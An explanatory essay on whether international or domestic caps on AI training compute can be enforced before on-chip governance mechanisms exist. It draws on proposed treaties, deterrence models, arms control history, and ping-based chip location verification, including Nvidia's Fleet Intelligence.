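# Can Compute Caps Bind Before Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms Are Deployed?

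## Compute caps and the argument that they must wait for new hardware

A compute cap is a legal or treaty limit on how much computation may be used to train an AI model, or on how much computing hardware anyone may gather in one place. Several research and campaign groups have proposed caps to hold back AI systems they consider too dangerous to build. They target computation because it is easier to limit in advance than capability. A developer can calculate how much computation a training run will take before it begins. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, argues that nobody knows what a model can do until it has been trained, and that by then it may be too late.

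### Training compute, chips and clusters

Training a neural network means repeatedly adjusting the billions of numbers inside it until it does its task well. This work is arithmetic, and it is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on two numbers with a decimal point. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, while FLOP/s is the number of operations that a chip or group of chips performs each second. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and MIRI estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars.

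This work runs on accelerators, or AI chips. Analysts convert other chips into equivalents of Nvidia's H100 ("H100-equivalents") so that they can add up a mixed stock. A cluster is a set of accelerators with connections fast enough to train one model together. In one of MIRI's examples, sixteen H100s would need 730 days to perform 10^24 FLOP, or about 10^15 FLOP/s per chip. At that rate, 1,000 H100s would take twelve days, and 100,000 would take less than three hours.

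A cap on training runs limits the total computation used, so sixteen chips running for two years count about the same against it as a thousand running for twelve days. To check such a cap, an authority has to know what the chips did over the whole period. A cap on clusters limits computing capacity, so the authority has to know how many chips are in one place and how they are connected. That is easier to inspect, but a cluster cap may not remain a reliable substitute for a cap on training runs. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025), a report from Oxford, makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train large models across several data centres with little loss of efficiency. If that proves true, a developer could stay under the cluster cap at every site and still carry out a very large run.

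Both kinds of cap differ from the compute thresholds already in law. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. Its developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but may still train the model. A 2023 US executive order used a threshold for clusters as well, 10^20 operations per second together with fast networking, which triggered a duty to report. The next administration revoked the order in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that both regimes relied on companies' self-reported figures, with no independent technical means of checking them.

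### Four proposed caps

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for verifying and enforcing international AI agreements and found numbers in four of them. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, describe a "pause button" for large training runs. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, all members of MIRI's governance team, drafted a treaty for a coalition under the United States and China. *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, combine a ban at the top with a licensing tier below it. The limits, as the appendix of Koopmanschap and Barten gives them, are these:

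| Proposal | Training run: forbidden above | Training run: licensed or monitored above | Processing speed: forbidden above | Processing speed or cluster: licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none given | none given | none given |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | none given | 16 H100-equivalents |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^17 FLOP/s |
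| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^18 FLOP/s |

Some of the entries need explanation. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^25 FLOP only as a figure that regulatory proposals often cite for an initial ceiling; Koopmanschap, an author of both papers, lists it as a strict limit. The 10^20 FLOP/s in Aguirre's row limits how fast anyone may run a finished model, not the size of a cluster, on the reasoning that a system which thinks very quickly is dangerous in its own right. Aguirre's lower figure, 10^18 FLOP/s, does apply to clusters. A cluster of that size, about 1,000 H100s, would need regular permission from a remote authority to keep computing. The treaty of Scher and colleagues allows groups of more than sixteen H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) only in monitored facilities. It also bans further training of an existing model at a separate threshold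 of 10^23 FLOP. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief for national governments by the campaign group ControlAI, repeats the lower tier in *A Narrow Path* as a training licence above 10^25 FLOP and a compute licence for data centres above 10^17 FLOP/s, or roughly 100 H100s.

The highest of these caps allows a thousand times as much training compute as the lowest. A cap binds an actor when it makes that actor train less than it otherwise would, and by that definition the proposals would bind to very different degrees, even leaving enforcement aside. The limit of 10^24 FLOP is below the training compute of DeepSeek-R1 and of gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model that took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, so it would have stopped work that was ordinary in 2025. Aguirre's limit was above the training compute of any existing model when the essay appeared in March 2025, so it would have forbidden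 only later, larger models.

A cap's effect also depends on which computation it counts. Aguirre includes data preparation and fine-tuning, and when a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, the large model's training counts towards the small one's total. A narrower definition would leave an obvious way around the cap. The cap also has to fall over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third every year, so a fixed cap would permit increasingly capable models. Most of the proposals therefore let some body lower the limit, and each reduction brings smaller clusters within its scope.

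### Chip features and the three jobs of enforcement

All four proposals rely at some point on hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions in or attached to an AI chip that report on its use, verify it or limit it. Modern phones have similar functions, which is why a thief often cannot use a stolen one. According to Aguirre, an accelerator could use timed signals to establish roughly where it is, connect only to chips on an approved list, stop after a licensed amount of computation until it receives fresh permission, and produce cryptographic proof of the code, data and compute behind a model. A few of the components are already on sale, but Ansari, who rated 20 mechanisms on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative", placed trustworthy on-chip FLOP counting among those that still require research and development. Al Ramiah and colleagues also concede that some of their mechanisms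 are not ready, especially those that involve hardware changes.

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any collection of chips large enough to break an agreement must be under control, and they divide enforcement into three jobs.

One task is to keep known chips within the rules. The authority knows about the facility and must make sure that nobody there does a forbidden run. Inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, on-chip functions and repeat runs of declared work can all help. If doubt remains, the authority can have the power cut to the whole building, which is crude and costly but requires no new chip.

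An authority could also bring new chips under control as they leave the factory, which is easier because the supply chain is very narrow. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced processors, and three firms supply the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators need. With the cooperation of these companies and their governments, the authority could follow each chip from production to installation or, in the worst case, halt production.

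The remaining task is to find chips that owners have not declared to the authority, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to fail here first. They judge that a facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draws about 10 megawatts, is still mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite, if nobody has tried to hide it. Smaller facilities are much harder to detect, and with deliberate concealment they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The 10,000 figure rests, as they admit, on a single piece of open research, and intelligence agencies may do better. How long a hidden site of that size would take to exceed a cap depends on how high the cap is. At the rate in MIRI's example, 10,000 H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in little more than a day but would need over three years to reach 10^27.

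Chip features could make known chips cheaper to monitor and new ones easier to track. They do much less about an old accelerator in an unknown building because, as Scher and colleagues note, its owner could decline to install the firmware update that would add the feature.

### The argument for waiting

If the features are so useful and mostly not in place, it is tempting to conclude that caps have to wait for them. Set out in full, the argument runs as follows:

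1. A cap binds only if violations are likely to be caught in time.
2. Catching violations requires knowing where chips are and what they compute.
3. Only functions in the chip can supply that knowledge.
4. Those functions will not cover the world's chips for years.
5. Therefore caps cannot bind until then.

The conclusion seems to follow from the premises, so anyone who wants an interim cap, one in force before the chip features exist, has to deny at least one of them. But the conclusion applies to caps of any height and violations by anyone, and enforcement differs from one violator to another. A regulator can search a domestic developer's offices, and a court can summon its employees. A foreign buyer takes chips out of the seller's jurisdiction, though it may want to buy more. A rival state controls who enters its territory and can use its intelligence services to hide violations. Premise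 3 could easily be false for the domestic developer and true for the rival state, in which case the argument would rule out some caps but not others.

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo on the website of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, comes closest to making the whole argument. It argues that the success of any rule on AI safety depends on whether governments can guarantee that no serious attempt to break it would work. Without that guarantee, the memo predicts, each side will keep worrying about who gets more powerful systems first. Penalties after the fact may not be enough, since a catastrophe could make them pointless. The memo proposes putting a secure processor beside each accelerator to check every job against agreed rules, including a limit on total training FLOP. Nobody would be able to bypass the processor without destroying the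 device.

The memo's demand that violations be technically impossible is stronger than premise 1, which requires only that someone is likely to catch them. Inspectors and sales records seem unable, almost by definition, to meet that stronger demand. But the memo states its case conditionally ("if these assumptions are true"), and it nowhere says that governments should delay a cap.

Ansari supports premise 4 and, for treaties, leans towards premise 3. The paper argues that international proposals depend on mechanisms that do not yet exist in a form fit for governance, and that the mechanisms treaty verification needs most are the least mature. It adopts an earlier estimate of 18 months to four years for development and a further four years for wide enough deployment, or five and a half to eight years in all. Ansari sets a lower standard of proof than the memo, asking for hardware that shows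 signs of tampering, on the model of nuclear inspections, rather than hardware that nobody can tamper with. The paper also rates cloud companies' billing records and coarse monitoring of electricity use as deployable now, which may matter a good deal for a domestic cap. Waiting may be risky because, according to the paper, the concentration of chip manufacturing that makes control feasible is eroding, perhaps about as fast as the new mechanisms can be deployed.

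Harack and colleagues accept that new on-chip functions would take years, but reject the claim that only such functions would work. Devices elsewhere in a data centre, such as in the network equipment, could supply nearly any kind of information about what the chips are doing, and a focused effort might design, build and deploy them in as little as several months. This directly contradicts premise 3. Still, their report rates the regulation of computations in data centres as not verifiable if states tried it now, and as verifiable after five years of serious effort. The rating rests on pessimistic assumptions, including that rules may have to cover military and intelligence computing without exposing secrets. A simpler rule, or parties willing to reveal more, might make verification possible sooner.

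MIRI's team goes further, claiming in its *Summary* (2026) of its verification work that in-person inspection "could be implemented almost immediately with current technology". Inspectors would count chips, look for tampering and install cameras. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues therefore begins with inspectors who have continuous physical access and leaves on-chip mechanisms for later, when they could permit more uses with fewer visits. They believe the treaty would be technically sufficient if states put it into force today, and they identify a lack of political will as the obstacle. Aguirre also starts without new chips, by having the US government ask companies to stop any run above the cap. But Aguirre disputes premise 4 too, arguing that accelerators already contain what a first version of hardware control needs and that firmware updates could provide many of the functions.

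The opponents of premise 3 disagree about what should replace chip features. Harack and colleagues think human inspectors could be organised quickly but are too unreliable, and too much of a security problem, to support an agreement on their own. The MIRI treaty relies on inspectors at first, together with intelligence agencies that search for undeclared chips. MIRI concedes that a cluster of sixteen H100s, the size at which its monitoring would begin, "probably isn't reliably monitorable".

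## What makes a cap bind

The argument for waiting assumes that a cap binds only if someone is likely to catch violations in time. Whether that is true depends on what "bind" means, how likely detection must be, and how much time there is to catch a violation.

A cap binds an actor only if the actor trains less because of it, so a limit can be in force and bind nobody. The Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, which the United States and Russia signed in 2002, had no verification methods of its own, and its limits officially applied for a single day, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). American intelligence agencies expected Russia to comply anyway, because a larger arsenal was expensive to maintain.

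Other treaties have set limits well below what the parties already had. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships, and the START treaty of 1991, which required the United States and the Soviet Union each to phase out more than 4,000 warheads. Their own limit of 10^24 FLOP is also below existing levels, since by their count between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it by mid-2025. A cap far above the largest planned run does nothing at first, though it may bind later. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, reports that the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. At that pace, developers would take about a year and a half to reach a cap set at ten times the current maximum.

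A reporting threshold like the EU's may delay a training run or make it more expensive, but it is not meant to make the run smaller. Rivals could still benefit from one. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers an agreement in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. Both could keep developing AI, with less risk of a surprise. Daley calls this a weaker bargain than a cap.

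A cap may bind even an actor that breaks it. Suppose the cap is 10^24 FLOP, and without it a company would have trained a model with 10^27. If the company secretly uses 10^25 FLOP on a small cluster because it fears a larger one would attract attention, it violates the cap, but the cap still reduces its largest run by 99%. Other companies will obey simply because the cap is the law. The premise is therefore too strong as a claim about all actors. It best fits an actor that would ignore the cap entirely if it could get away with it.

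### Deterrence

Such an actor will comply only if cheating looks like a bad bet. Let G be its gain from the forbidden run, L its loss if someone catches it, and p the chance that someone catches it in time. The threat deters when

p × L > G

This version is slightly too strict, because it assumes the violator keeps the whole gain even when the authority stops the run. If stopping the run also eliminates the gain, the condition becomes p × L > (1 − p) × G. When the loss is four times the gain, p has to exceed 25% under the strict version and 20% under the other. So "likely" has no fixed value, because a severe penalty can make up for mediocre detection, up to a point.

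The relevant p is the one for the route where a violator is least likely to be caught. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that a violator trying to avoid detection will exploit the weakest part of the system. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations at declared data centres but only 20% at hidden ones, then p is 20% for anyone with a hidden data centre, however good the inspections are elsewhere.

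The loss varies at least as much. A government can fine a domestic developer, close its data centre or prosecute its managers, and these penalties could easily outweigh the profit from one model. A foreign buyer mostly risks losing access to future chips. That threat should deter a cloud company that buys accelerators every year much more than a front company that wants a single shipment. Other governments can respond to a rival state by imposing sanctions, starting a race of their own or using force, but each of these also hurts the governments that do it. The rival state's gain may also be enormous. Daley argues that if a large lead in AI brought a lasting and decisive advantage, the leading state would have no incentive to accept monitoring.

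Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, modelled the case of rival states more fully. One state may arm in secret while another watches from outside and rewards it for as long as it appears to comply. In each period, covert arming costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, the other state detects it with probability τ. A deal without inspections is possible if

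δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ δλ × P − k

Here S is the surplus, the total value the deal creates for the two states compared with its collapse. P is the prize, or how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapons than after a collapse, and δ is a discount on future gains. The left side is the expected loss of the deal's benefits, and the right side is the expected prize minus the cost of seeking it. In this model, a cheat can lose at most what the deal was worth, so nobody can simply raise the penalty, and a treaty that offers a state very little does little to deter it from cheating.

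The faster cheating can succeed, the larger the surplus must be for a cap to hold. Suppose the other state has a 10% chance per period of spotting an unfinished effort, and leave out discounting and the cost of arming. The surplus must then be worth at least 9% of the prize if the covert work has a 1% chance of succeeding in each period, and at least 53% if it has a 10% chance. Coe and Vaynman also assume that everyone learns immediately when arming has succeeded, which is a safer assumption for battleships than for model weights.

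### Assurance

Deterrence addresses a party's own temptation to cheat, while assurance addresses its beliefs about whether the others will cheat. A state that would prefer everyone to hold back might still break the cap because it expects its rivals to break it. If a state gains B by complying when the others comply, loses C by complying when they do not, and thinks the others are complying with probability q, it will comply when q × B > (1 − q) × C. If the loss is four times the gain, the state must be more than 80% confident that the others are complying. Punishing the state more severely would not address its fear that they are cheating.

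Baker notes that weak verification makes cheating less risky and gives each party more reason to cheat before the others do. But the risk of being caught can deter cheating even when verification can't fully assure each party that the others are complying. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites, and its strongest agreements also let it investigate suspected secret ones. Baker found only one known case, Iran, of a state pursuing nuclear weapons under such an agreement. Yet for 2021 the agency was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with these agreements had undeclared nuclear material or activities. The low number of known cases may partly reflect who signed, because states that want a bomb have reason to refuse the strongest inspections.

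A domestic developer mainly needs to know that its competitors face the same regulator. The government imposing the cap has a harder problem because it must also persuade its own politicians that foreign rivals will not race ahead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. According to Baker and colleagues, technology lobbyists appear to have reversed a push for regulation in Congress by arguing that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China. When the buyer is foreign, the exporting government wants assurance and can make it a condition of sale.

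Rival states cannot impose such a condition on each other. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted therefore supports separate American and Chinese efforts to verify compliance, so that neither country has to rely entirely on a shared inspectorate.

### How long a violation takes

The time available for detection depends on the height of the cap and the size of the cluster. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the formula: multiply the peak FLOP/s of a chip by its utilisation (the share of the peak that it achieves), the number of seconds and the number of chips. An H100 has a peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s when it works with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation it does about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP a day, which leads to these times:

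| Cap | H100 chip-days | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 29,000 | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 290,000 | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 29 million | 79 years | 8 years | 290 days |

These times are two and a half times as long as those in MIRI's example because MIRI assumes 50% utilisation and 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast. Scher and colleagues consider those settings realistic but optimistic. A cautious authority would plan for the faster rate, at which 100,000 chips would reach 10^27 FLOP in under four months.

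Detection is timely only if enough of the run remains for someone to intervene. If the authority discovers the run after the developer has trained and copied the model, it has what Daley calls "information, not a warning". The IAEA applies the same reasoning to nuclear material. It typically inspects every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material, to discover a diversion before the state could finish a weapon.

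At 10^27 FLOP, a similar timetable might work. A run of 290 days would span several quarterly visits, and monthly visits would leave a margin at the faster rate. A violator would also need either several years or something like 100,000 chips, which Scher and colleagues consider hard to hide. At 10^25 FLOP, monthly visits could miss a run on 10,000 chips altogether, and a site with 100,000 would need almost continuous monitoring. At 10^24 FLOP, a large declared data centre could break the cap overnight, and a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could do it in a month. A cap that low therefore needs continuous monitoring at known sites and a serious search for unknown ones.

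Baker and colleagues designed their verification methods for what they call large-scale computing, meaning thousands of advanced chips working for several months. Five thousand H100s running for three months would perform about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so a cap of 10^24 FLOP would apply to runs smaller than those the methods were meant to cover. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* makes the stronger claim that inspectors who question staff and examine the hardware could make unapproved training runs extremely difficult to hide. This is much more plausible for a run that takes nine months than for one that takes seven hours.

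The deadline is less strict for a company that stays within reach of the courts. A developer that expects investigators to examine its records next year may well decide against a forbidden run, even if nobody could have stopped the run at the time. Under a domestic cap, detection can therefore often wait until just before the developer profits from the model, provided that the model does no irreversible harm first. A rival state has less to fear from late discovery, because by then it has the model and other governments face a stronger opponent.

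### Ships, missiles and pathogens

States have agreed to binding arms limits without any inspections, as in the Washington Naval Treaty. Coe and Vaynman attribute its success to the ships, which were huge and took years to build, usually in the open. The British Admiralty expected to hear of any new battleship before long, which would have left time to respond. Spies could have missed small breaches of the tonnage limits, but these would not have mattered much. The treaty and a later one signed in London suppressed competition in large warships until the mid-1930s, though the powers continued to compete in other arms.

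Missiles in fixed silos were similarly easy to watch once satellites had improved. Talks on a freeze failed in 1964, but by 1972 satellites were good enough for the United States and the Soviet Union to conclude the SALT I agreements, which capped offensive missiles and missile defences. The Soviets had rejected inspections for fear of espionage, so each side relied on its own satellites and other intelligence. Treaties can make such monitoring easier by forbidding interference with the other side's surveillance. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, examined data on 33 arms control treaties and found ten clauses of this kind, all in bilateral treaties. The superpowers accused each other of breaches under agreements with such limited verification, but Baker reports no accusation of massive cheating except under a treaty that had not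 been ratified.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had a far worse outcome. It banned an entire class of weapons but created no standing system of verification. Although it was in force for both superpowers, it arguably bound neither. The United States had already renounced its biological weapons in 1969, and the Soviet Union signed the convention and then ran a very large secret weapons programme, partly under the cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

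Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, study how the overlap between civilian and military uses affects arms control. Daley draws on their work to explain why missiles in silos are easier to limit than biotechnology. A silo is fixed in place and has few civilian uses, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons. The plant around it may also contain commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. Daley adds that talks on verifying the Biological Weapons Convention also failed for ordinary political reasons, including disputes over biodefence and export controls.

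A large cluster of accelerators resembles a warship in that it is expensive, uses a great deal of power, and has main components that only a few companies can make. Like a fermenter, though, it has both permitted and forbidden uses, since the same chips can serve ordinary customers or carry out a forbidden training run. The finished model is easier to copy than a ship or a pathogen. A cap on clusters therefore resembles the naval treaties more than a cap on training runs does.

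Perhaps the closest parallel is with aircraft between the world wars. The powers that had limited battleships never managed to limit air forces. Aeroplanes were visible, but factories that built civilian ones could soon switch to building bombers, and governments could not agree on how to tell the two industries apart from outside. Inspections had worked in defeated Germany, but Britain opposed being inspected itself, partly because inspections would have shown how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

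Coe and Vaynman generalise from cases like this one. Inspections must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. If deterrence requires revealing more than is safe, no deal is possible. Good design can reduce this conflict. For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States devised a sensor for a Soviet missile factory that could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles.

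This conflict need not arise between a government and its own developers, who worry mainly about leaks to competitors, but it could be severe between the United States and China. Daley points out that a monitor checking a training run might learn how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power and which facilities support national security work. States that fear this restrict access, which leaves more uncertainty about compliance, and opponents of the agreement then use that uncertainty to demand more access.

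One solution is to choose a limit that outsiders can check. In the nuclear test ban talks of 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect. Coe and Vaynman argue that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a small amount of cheating changes the balance of power less. By the same reasoning, rival states could start with a high compute cap, which only a very large and lengthy training run could break. But such a cap would permit most of the training that the lower caps are meant to stop.

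The nuclear record only partly supports going ahead without chip features. Baker is optimistic about AI treaties that use verification built into chips, after substantial preparation. Weak nuclear inspection systems also failed badly. The IAEA's earlier agreements focused on declared sites, and the agency missed secret nuclear facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Still, Baker observes that all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones, and that governments strengthened inspections because Iraq's secret programme had nearly succeeded. An interim cap could develop in the same way, as long as an early failure was not catastrophic.

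### Credible and symbolic caps

A credible interim cap needs evidence from someone other than the party under suspicion. A developer's declaration of its training compute is useful mainly if an outsider can compare it with something the developer does not control, such as an electricity bill or a chip seller's records. Likewise, a government that supplies all the evidence about its own companies can conceal a violation as easily as they can. Under SALT I, each side gathered its own evidence about the other, whereas the Biological Weapons Convention had no routine means of producing evidence.

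Credibility also depends on how quickly the authority can detect and stop a violation. It should be able to say how long the shortest feasible violation would take, how often it checks, and how long it would need to stop a run it found. An annual audit might be enough to deter a domestic developer under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, but it would give a rival state no warning of a run that takes 29 days.

Finally, someone has to act on evidence of a violation. Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis of enforcement does not cover this step, or how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that states have tended not to call for special inspections of suspected violators backed by a great power. They suggest that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. Daley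 proposes that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and on a series of responses, such as tighter inspections or the loss of market access. A legislature can write comparable penalties into a domestic cap, and an exporting government can write them into a foreign buyer's licence. Such penalties will deter a rival state only if its leaders believe that other governments would impose them despite the harm to themselves.

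## Verifying where chips are

Location verification is closer to general use than any other chip feature that proposed caps rely on. Nvidia offers software that reports where its accelerators are, and a bill in the US Congress would make exporters verify locations. Both serve export control, since smugglers keep evading US restrictions on sales of the best American chips to China. Export officials mostly want to know that a chip is not in a forbidden country, but an authority enforcing a cap may need to know which building it is in and how many other chips are there.

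### Timing a reply

The leading method is ping-based location verification, which relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted organisation runs a "landmark" server at a known place. The server sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its own secret cryptographic key and returns the result, and the server stops the clock and checks the signature. The owner cannot prepare the reply in advance because the number is new every time, or substitute another chip because no other chip holds the same key.

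The time between challenge and reply limits how far away the chip can be. If the signal travels at speed v and the round trip takes time t, the distance d satisfies

d ≤ v × t / 2

The time a chip takes to reply to a server limits how far away it can be. The signal has to travel there and back, so the maximum distance is half the reply time multiplied by the signal's speed. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond through optical fibre and 300 km through a vacuum. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 km if the signal went through fibre. An authority that does not know how the signal travelled should use the vacuum speed, which gives 1,500 km. That may be enough for a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. Kuala Lumpur is about 2,000 km from the nearest point in mainland China, so a chip that replies to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds cannot be in mainland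 China.

A fast reply is good evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow one is at most a reason to investigate, because congestion, indirect routes and the chip's own processing all add time. A reply after 40 milliseconds could come from 6,000 km away or from the same city.

Locating a chip precisely is hard because every unexplained millisecond in the round trip adds at least 100 km to the upper bound on its distance from the server. A single server can place a chip within 20 miles (32 km) only if the whole round trip takes about a third of a millisecond, so the server has to be close to the data centre. Several servers can narrow the area, since the chip must lie within range of all of them.

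*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compared pings with two more familiar methods. GPS can be accurate to about three metres, but its signals may not reach into a data centre, and someone with $200 of equipment can fake them. Nearby masts and wifi routers can locate a phone to within 50 to 500 metres in most cities, but this infrastructure is insecure. The paper estimated that pings are accurate to within 10 to 1,000 km, but still favoured them because they are harder to fake and probably need no new hardware.

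Capable adversaries could still manipulate the results, and the method fails if someone copies a chip's key. IAPS thought that a central chip registry would make large-scale faking impractical for most non-state adversaries. It also judged that GPS and similar methods were probably secure enough for an owner that is very worried about discovery, such as an international company under strict supervision. The technology needed therefore depends on whom the cap is meant to bind. But all of these methods require the owner's cooperation. Pings can support an owner's claim about where a chip is, but an outsider can't use them to track a chip that its owner has disconnected.

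### CSET's assessment

In September 2026, *Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), provided a fuller assessment. It compared physical inspections, mail inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation (including GPS, network-based methods and pings) on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. Feldgoise told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that the other methods fell short on security, and that some were also too inaccurate or too hard to verify.

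The team simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate what inspections and pings would each cost and how many diverted chips each would detect. In every scenario, pings detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections. Pings also scale better as the number of chips grows. But the comparison concerns smuggling, and inspections might be more useful for enforcing a cap. An inspector can see how the chips in a building are connected and whether the owner has added others, and a count of diverted chips reflects neither.

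CSET recommends a central ping system, with physical inspections to follow up its leads. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, would at first let each company choose its own method. After a testing period, it could require the best one or keep letting companies choose. Because a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, a single organisation would be responsible throughout for knowing where each chip should be and reporting when it is somewhere else. BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties could take on that responsibility, but CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

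The report describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial". IAPS was more optimistic in 2024, when it expected a software-only system to cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. By 2025, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, IAPS expected the system to need 100 to 500 new servers near major data centres, at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Even the upper figure would buy only about 400 H100s at the price Scher and colleagues use, so the servers would be cheap compared with the chips they check. A demonstration on H100s used Google's existing cloud servers, which suggests the cost could be lower still. These figures cover the technology but not the investigators needed to follow up its alerts.

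In return, the government would get leads on diverted chips, and smugglers would have to spend money on evading the checks. Feldgoise told Tavenner that it is unknowable how much smuggling this would deter. The report also argues that the debate has paid too little attention to the method's shortcomings. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) describes two of them, relying on an account of the report in Tech Times. Pings are accurate to about 20 miles at best, so they cannot reliably tell nearby data centres apart. They also cannot show who is using a chip, and the user may be a customer renting it from another country. Tech Times adds that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted location.

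An error of 20 miles hardly matters to an export official checking whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but it is a much bigger problem for a cap. A circle with that radius covers more than 3,000 square kilometres, enough to contain a declared data centre and many undeclared ones. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would require chips to stay in monitored facilities. Pings alone could not show that they had, because a chip moved to a warehouse across town would give much the same reading.

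### From optional software to a requirement

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". That December the company announced the tool it now calls Fleet Intelligence, under the heading "Opt-In NVIDIA Software Enables Data Center Fleet Management". Operators would be able to use it to monitor the health of their chips. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, citing Reuters, reported that it could also indicate which country a chip was in, provided that the operator signed up. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the type of accelerator Nvidia makes.)

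Participation has since become less voluntary. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* repeats a report that cloud providers in the region had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "non-US Neocloud providers", which are companies outside the US that specialise in renting out AI chips. It said customers can use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress*, cites Bloomberg's view that the wider package of measures was a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

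Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. By comparison, Tavenner cites an estimate that over 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 alone.

The announcement gives no start date and does not specify which chips the requirement covers. Voltgrid News points out that it also does not specify what will happen to an operator that refuses. Nvidia's developer blog lists three chip generations that the software supports, which are Hopper (including the H100) and the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Attestation, the cryptographic proof of a chip's identity, works only on the newer two, and Nvidia's installation guide confirms that Hopper chips can run the software without it. The lack of attestation on Hopper may be a limit of the software rather than of the chip, since the earlier demonstration used H100s and the method depends on a chip proving its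 identity.

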